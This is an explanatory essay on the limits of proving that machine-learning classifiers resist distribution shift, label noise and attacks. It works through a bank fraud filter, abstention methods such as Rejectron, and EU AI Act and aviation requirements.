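For some classes, certifying a filter takes far more data than learning one. A rule on yes/no features is monotone if switching a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the verdict from fraud to legitimate. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both classes have ordinary learning algorithms whose running time grows roughly as $2^{\sqrt d}$. Klivans and colleagues proved that for large $d$, a learner that meets their two conditions needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or test examples, even if every label is correct.

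The reason is easiest to see for monotone rules. Suppose the new messages come from a hidden list of random feature combinations. The learner can't distinguish this list from a truly random sample until it sees repeats, which takes exponentially many examples if the list is long enough. With many features, each of two random combinations almost always has a feature the other lacks, so a monotone rule can label the list in almost any way without noticeably changing the labels of ordinary training examples. A learner that accepts truly random samples must therefore also accept the list, where its filter does no better than guessing.

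With 10,000 features, the exponents are 400 for certifying and about 100 for learning. With the bank's 300 features, $2^{0.04d}$ is only 4,096, so this theorem does not rule out certifying a filter for the bank.

### Declining to answer

Rejecting a whole month of messages because a few are strange would serve customers poorly. The filter could instead pass individual messages to staff. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how to choose these messages so that few errors remain, even if an attacker knows the filter and the algorithm and can write any messages. This guarantee holds if the true rule belongs to the class and doesn't change, and the training labels are correct.

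Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary filter $h$. It then searches the class for a rule that agrees with $h$ on the whole archive but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the unlabelled new messages. If it finds one, it rejects every message on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining messages until no such rule exists.

The proof is short. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the archive, because both fit every label. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share ε of the new messages that remain, the true rule would be the kind of rule Rejectron searches for, so the search would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new messages, so the search takes fewer than 1/ε rounds.

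The fraudster who sent 5,000 copies of one successful scam would fail against this method. His copies make up 4.8% of the new messages, so with ε = 2%, Rejectron can't stop while $h$ is wrong about all of them, and because they are identical it has to reject them all. A method that judged each message separately could not detect them. If he sent only 1,000 copies, they would be about 1% of traffic, which is below ε, and they could all get through.

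The filter must also avoid rejecting ordinary messages. For a class with VC dimension $V$ (the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way) and $n$ messages in each of the two samples, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that errors and wrongful rejections can both stay below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V}{n}\log_2 (2n)}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Linear rules on 300 features have a VC dimension of 301. With 100,000 messages in each sample, the bound is 33%. The bank would need about 5.6 million old and 5.6 million new messages to reduce it to 5%. At ε = 2% and the present archive size, the theory gives no useful limit on how many ordinary messages the filter would reject.

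No limit on the share of new messages rejected holds in every case, because the filter may have to reject them all if they are all of an unfamiliar kind. The share rejected is at most the share of old messages that the filter would reject plus the total variation distance between the old and new messages. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections can fall unfairly on groups that are rare in the training data. If the bank opened its branch in Portugal, most messages from customers there might have to wait for a clerk.

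Label noise does more harm here than in a test that accepts or rejects all the new data. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both the old and the new messages, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below about √η. For η = 3%, this limit is about 17%, up to a constant factor.

Noise does so much damage because an attacker can send only the kinds of message that are often mislabelled. If the bank's staff missed no parcel notices, the other frauds make up 4% of the archive, and 75% of them are mislabelled, compared with 3% of the archive overall. The filter could reject everything that resembles these frauds, but then it would also reject at least 4% of ordinary traffic.

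Computing time is another obstacle, because each round of Rejectron must find the rule that best fits an arbitrary set of labels, which is computationally hard for most classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a method that needs less computation. It separates the messages that $h$ labels fraud from those it labels legitimate. Within each group, it trains classifiers to recognise new messages that clearly don't resemble old ones, and rejects those messages. These classifiers must almost never mistake an old message for a new one, but they may miss some new ones.

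Kalai and Kanade proved that any method for this kind of abstention could also solve that one-sided learning problem, so the requirement can't be weakened further. Even for conjunctions, such as "contains a link and asks for a password", an efficient method would solve a problem that had long been open when they wrote. Goel and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty by assuming Gaussian or uniform training inputs. They use outlier removal to decide which messages to reject, but for linear rules with noisy labels the running time is about $d^{1/\varepsilon^4}$, so the exponent is 10,000 at ε = 0.1.

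### Predictions that must be correct

The certificates for single inputs described earlier prove only that a verdict stays the same for nearby inputs. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) presents a learner that either gives a verdict with a radius within which the verdict is guaranteed to be correct, or gives no guarantee.

Suppose each message has a suspicion score, and messages above some unknown threshold are frauds. The highest-scoring legitimate message in the archive has a score of 0.3 and the lowest-scoring fraud 0.7. Every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 fits the archive, and all of them classify a message with a score of 0.9 as fraud, so that classification must be correct. It is still correct if an attacker has moved the score by less than 0.2. Some of these thresholds classify a score of 0.5 as fraud and others as legitimate, so the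 learner gives no guarantee there.

The same reasoning works for any class of rules. A verdict on a message is certain if every rule that fits the archive gives that verdict, because the true rule is one of them. If two such rules give different verdicts, either could be the true one, so no learner can guarantee a verdict on that message. The guarantee doesn't depend on where the message came from, and it can hold even if old and new messages don't overlap. Balcan and colleagues proved that for linear rules and certain well-behaved distributions, the learner can guarantee most verdicts on shifted data.

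One wrong label can invalidate the proof. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4, and staff labelled a fraud scoring 0.5 "legitimate". The true rule no longer fits the archive, so the learner rules it out and wrongly guarantees that a fraud scoring 0.45 is legitimate.

Balcan and colleagues also give a version that tolerates noise, in which the learner guarantees a prediction only if every rule with a training error of at most ν agrees on it. For the bank, ν must be at least 3% to include the true rule. If the class also contains a rule that repeats all the staff's mistakes, that rule and the true rule disagree on the 3,000 missed frauds, so the learner would correctly give no guarantee for any of these messages. But a class as rich as large neural networks contains rules that fit the archive and disagree almost everywhere else, so the learner could guarantee hardly anything. Balcan and colleagues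 leave open how to run the method efficiently for neural networks.

### Testing the noise itself

Random errors do much less harm than arbitrary ones, so the bank would like to check which kind it has. It can't check directly, because measuring how often staff mislabel a particular message would require many copies of that message with independent labels, and in theory no input ever appears twice. The 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues on testing noise assumptions instead tests only the consequences of the noise model that matter for learning.

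One algorithm learns linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. It either rejects the dataset or returns a classifier with a certificate that no such rule fits the recorded labels better by more than ε. The certificate is valid for any dataset, even one written entirely by an attacker. The algorithm must accept when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels have Massart noise, meaning that each input has its own error rate, up to a ceiling clearly below 1/2.

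Random flips are the simplest case. Suppose the filter disagrees with 100 of 1,000 recorded labels, and someone proposes rotating its boundary by 18 degrees, a tenth of a half-turn. For Gaussian inputs, the old and new boundaries disagree on about a tenth of the messages, or 100. If the 100 apparent errors are spread evenly, about ten of them are among these messages, so the rotation would fix about ten apparent errors and add about 90.

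The algorithm has to rule out every possible rotation, but checking each one would take exponential time. Instead, the algorithm cuts the space into thin slices parallel to the filter's boundary and compares a limited set of moments in each slice with their Gaussian values. It does this once for all the messages and once for the apparent errors. If both match, no rotation can improve the filter by more than about ε. Under Massart noise, the errors may cluster, so the algorithm uses a different check. That check only requires that no slice has moments much larger than expected, so it still passes when the noise affects some inputs more than others.

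The running time is polynomial for any fixed gap $c$ between the noise ceiling and 1/2, but the degree of the polynomial grows as $c$ shrinks. At a noise rate of exactly 1/2, the labels are coin tosses. Ordinary learning is then trivial because every filter is equally good, but certification still requires the algorithm to confirm that no linear rule does better than guessing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish coin-toss labels from the labels in certain datasets where some linear rule does better than guessing. Goel and colleagues conclude that certification takes more than polynomial time in this case.

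The certificate concerns the recorded labels only, so a linear rule that repeated all of the staff's mistakes could earn it too.

### From linear rules to neural networks

These certificates are stronger in one respect than bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, because the bank doesn't have to guess how far the new data have moved. The results on testing noise also don't require the bank to trust the archive. However, most of the results cover only simple rules and idealised inputs, and real messages don't follow a Gaussian distribution. An algorithm that checks for Gaussian moments would reject the bank's data, so the bank would have no certificate.

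Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the accept-or-reject approach to networks that predict numbers. Their method needs weaker conditions on the training inputs, none on the new inputs, and a mild limit on the size of the labels. The algorithm compares a shorter list of features instead of every moment. It builds these features from both samples and checks that they vary together in the same way on old and new messages. For a network with one hidden layer of S-shaped (sigmoid) units and suitable bounded inputs, it runs in polynomial time.

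Deeper networks take much longer. For general networks of depth $t$ with $k$ neurons in the first hidden layer, the exponent of the running time includes a factor of $k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon$. With ten neurons, two hidden layers and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1,265, which gives roughly 10³⁸¹ steps if we ignore the other factors. Faster algorithms may exist, but modern networks have far more than ten neurons per layer.

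Label noise would weaken the certificate even if computing time were no problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure error as the square root of the average squared error, and guarantee at most the best training error plus λ plus ε. If the bank uses labels of 1 and −1 and a share η of them flip at random, the best training error and λ are each at least $\sqrt{4\eta(1-\eta)}$. A wrong verdict adds at least 1 to the squared error. The certificate therefore can't limit the share of wrong verdicts to less than

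$$16\,\eta\,(1-\eta).$$

At the bank's noise rate of 3%, this is 47%. If staff relabelled the archive and cut η to 0.1%, it would be 1.6%.

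## What laws and standards require

The proofs described so far either cover very little or depend on assumptions that the bank can't check. Regulators still have to decide which classifiers companies may sell and use, so they ask for other kinds of evidence. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Two of its articles deal directly with bad data and attackers.

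The bank's filter is probably exempt from both articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the exception covers any system whose main intended purpose is fraud detection. If the bank started using the filter's scores mainly to decide who gets a loan, the filter would be high-risk and both articles would apply.

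### What the Act asks of data

The current wording of the data rules, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. That includes where the data came from, how staff labelled them, and what the provider assumes they measure. The bank would have to record that 6,000 of its frauds came from one mailbox, and that "legitimate" often means only that nobody reported the message. Both facts would help an assessor, and the evidence for them is a record of how the bank collected and labelled the data.

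Article 10 also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". According to a recital, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes the labels. The article sets no maximum error rate, so it's hard to say whether the bank's 3% would pass. Rereading all 93,000 messages labelled "legitimate" at two a minute would take about 775 hours, which is possible, but a regulator might not expect it of a small firm.

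Auditing a sample can test part of this requirement. Suppose the bank relabels its archive, then rereads 500 of the messages still labelled "legitimate" and finds no frauds. If the second reader would have recognised any fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that at most 0.6% of those labels are wrong, which could still mean about 550 missed frauds.

The duty to look for bias covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A bank's fraud filter that relies on the word "parcel" lets fraud through without obviously doing any of these, so an assessor would more likely object that the data are unrepresentative. To check this, the bank could compare its archive with current traffic, but the frauds that staff overlook would be missing from both.

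Testing for discrimination often requires sorting people into groups using sensitive information, such as a customer's ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets providers use such information when other data is not enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects customers but makes it harder to repeat a worst-group test after the data changes.

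### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Its instructions for use must declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The bank could declare an accuracy of 99% against its recorded labels, even though the filter misses at least one fraud in five.

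Nobody can prove from the archive alone that the filter will perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, because the labels of future messages may change. The bank could offer tests on shifted data and a record of how it monitors the filter. Article 15 has a separate rule for systems that keep learning in use, because their biased outputs can influence their later inputs. The bank's filter would have this problem if it learned from messages it had passed and treated them all as legitimate.

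Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, whereas machine-learning research uses "robustness" to cover both ordinary changes in the data and deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares the article with this research, identifies shortcomings in its provisions, and aims to inform the standards that will fill in the details.

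The paragraph on attacks can be read as requiring either that systems withstand attacks or only that providers take measures against them. It first states that systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. It then requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, and a provider can show that it has taken these measures without showing that they work.

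The EU AI Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This description doesn't limit how much an input can differ from an existing one, so it covers a newly written pension scam as well as a parcel notice with two characters changed. A certificate of robustness to small edits therefore covers only part of what the law seems to require.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives little reason to expect a full proof of a classifier's safety soon. It describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences against altered inputs, but notes that each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. Developers therefore have to choose defences case by case and expect some to fail.

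A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. Under the Digital Omnibus, a system that satisfies the relevant conditions of that act counts as compliant, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. The declaration is an attestation, so its value as evidence depends on how well the underlying tests deal with poisoning and adversarial inputs. The first standard for the act appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

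The table gives the best evidence the bank could realistically offer for each duty.

| Requirement | Type of evidence | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Record of process | That the labels are right |
| Few errors in the data | Test result from rereading a sample | That both readers didn't miss the same frauds |
| Representative data | Test result from a comparison with current traffic | That uncaught and future frauds are similar |
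| Examination for bias | Record of process, test results by group | That no other group does worse |
| Accuracy | Test result | That the test labels are right |
| Consistency over the lifecycle | Test results on shifted data, record of monitoring | That other shifts do no harm |
| Resilience to poisoning | Record of who can add data, proof for a few changes | That larger attacks fail |
| Resilience to adversarial inputs | Test result from attacks, proof for small edits | That new messages and better attacks fail |

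*Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and limits and completed robustness test reports. A filter that did badly in the robustness tests could still get a "yes" for having a report.

### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems at the end of 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

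Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore launch a credit scorer in November 2027 and keep using it without correcting the wrong labels it was trained on. It is unclear whether retraining on corrected labels would count as a significant change. If it does, the bank has a reason not to correct the errors.

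Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements a company can check. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

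One European standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, was complete by October 2026, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. It covers how a provider organises its work, so a company can have a presumption of conformity for its management system even though nobody has agreed how many wrong labels are acceptable. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and computer vision were still in development.

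The cybersecurity draft is the most relevant to attacks. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, says the draft covers poisoning and adversarial examples and will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate. Those criteria could be test scores, required procedures or both. If they include a fixed set of attacks, developers may tune their systems to resist those attacks and neglect others.

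Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025) outlines a draft standard on bias that includes annotation bias, which is introduced by the people who label the data. Depending on the final text, the standard could cover the bank's missed frauds. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the process for writing the standards is also in dispute.

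The delay affects who assesses a system. For uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the bank would assess its own credit scorer. Some makers of regulated products can also assess themselves, but only if they apply harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Until those exist, these makers can't assess themselves.

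### How aviation narrows the problem

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply to aircraft. The Digital Omnibus instead requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The details are largely left to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, which set out its approach in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems work together with one.

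EASA's guidance relies mainly on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work. An applicant defines that domain, shows that the data cover it adequately, and tests the trained model within it. The system also has to monitor whether it is still inside the domain. The guidance covers models that don't keep learning in service, so the assessor examines the same model that is used in flight.

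For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, the domain might limit visibility, the height of the sun, the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. Dividing each of these into ten ranges gives 10,000 combinations. In each combination, 299 independent tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Covering every combination would take about three million tests, which is a lot but feasible with simulation.

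A failure rate of 1% is far too high for a critical aircraft function. For catastrophic failures, the usual aviation target is less than one per billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aviation therefore also relies on strict development processes, backup systems and pilots who can take over. The restricted domain makes the tests much more informative, but they still don't prove that the system is safe.

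The restriction works because weather isn't aimed at the camera's weak points. Suppose one frame in 500 fools the network when the visibility, sun, distance and angle are all within limits. On an ordinary landing, the next few frames would probably correct the error. But an attacker might find a pattern that produces the same error and paint it beside the runway, where it appears in every frame. All four measurements would still be within the domain, so a monitor that checks only those would raise no alarm.

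A more sensitive monitor might detect a strange pattern painted on a runway, but the attacker could look for a pattern that also fools the monitor. EASA asks applicants to assess such threats as information-security risks. Fences and guards also help by making it harder to paint the runway unnoticed.

The bank has much less control over its inputs. It could restrict the filter to English messages under 2,000 characters, but a fraudster can easily meet those limits. If it restricted the filter to messages resembling those in the archive and sent the rest to staff, the fraudster would have to imitate archived messages. That would probably stop some new scams, but it wouldn't help with the kinds of fraud that staff had already mislabelled.

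### Is process and testing enough?

One reason to accept process and tests as evidence is that a stricter rule could leave people with a worse classifier or none. If the law required a proof that no change of up to 8/255 in each pixel could alter a correct classification, there would be better evidence for the small CIFAR-10 network, with 32.2% proved accuracy, than for the leading network, which has 73.7% accuracy under attack but no such proof. Most people would still choose the leading network. A bank that dropped its fraud filter because nobody could certify it would let more fraud through.

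Requirements should also be proportionate to the potential harm. A missed scam can cost a customer a lot of money, but the bank may be able to reimburse the loss and block the message once someone reports it. Good records help the bank find out why the classifier missed it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only provided more time. On that view, also requiring mathematical proof would add to an already excessive burden.

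The objection is that an attacker, like the fraudster with his 5,000 copies, needs only one failure he can repeat. A provider could keep every required record, pass every test in a standard and still have an easily exploited weakness that no tester checked for.

Process and testing seem enough for the bank if it watches for repeated attacks and can respond within hours. They are much weaker support for a system in which one successful attack could kill people. For that system, the backup and fail-safe plans suggested in Article 15 may be more useful than the rest of the article, because a second safeguard can work even when the classifier is wrong. The two need to fail for different reasons, since a backup network trained on the same mislabelled data could miss the same attack.

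An assessor can make an attestation more honest by including the evidence for it. For example, the attestation could state that staff reread 500 messages and found 16 frauds, or that four testers spent 200 hours writing new scams and got 12 past the filter. Someone else can check these claims, but nobody has the proof needed to claim that "the system is resilient to adversarial examples".
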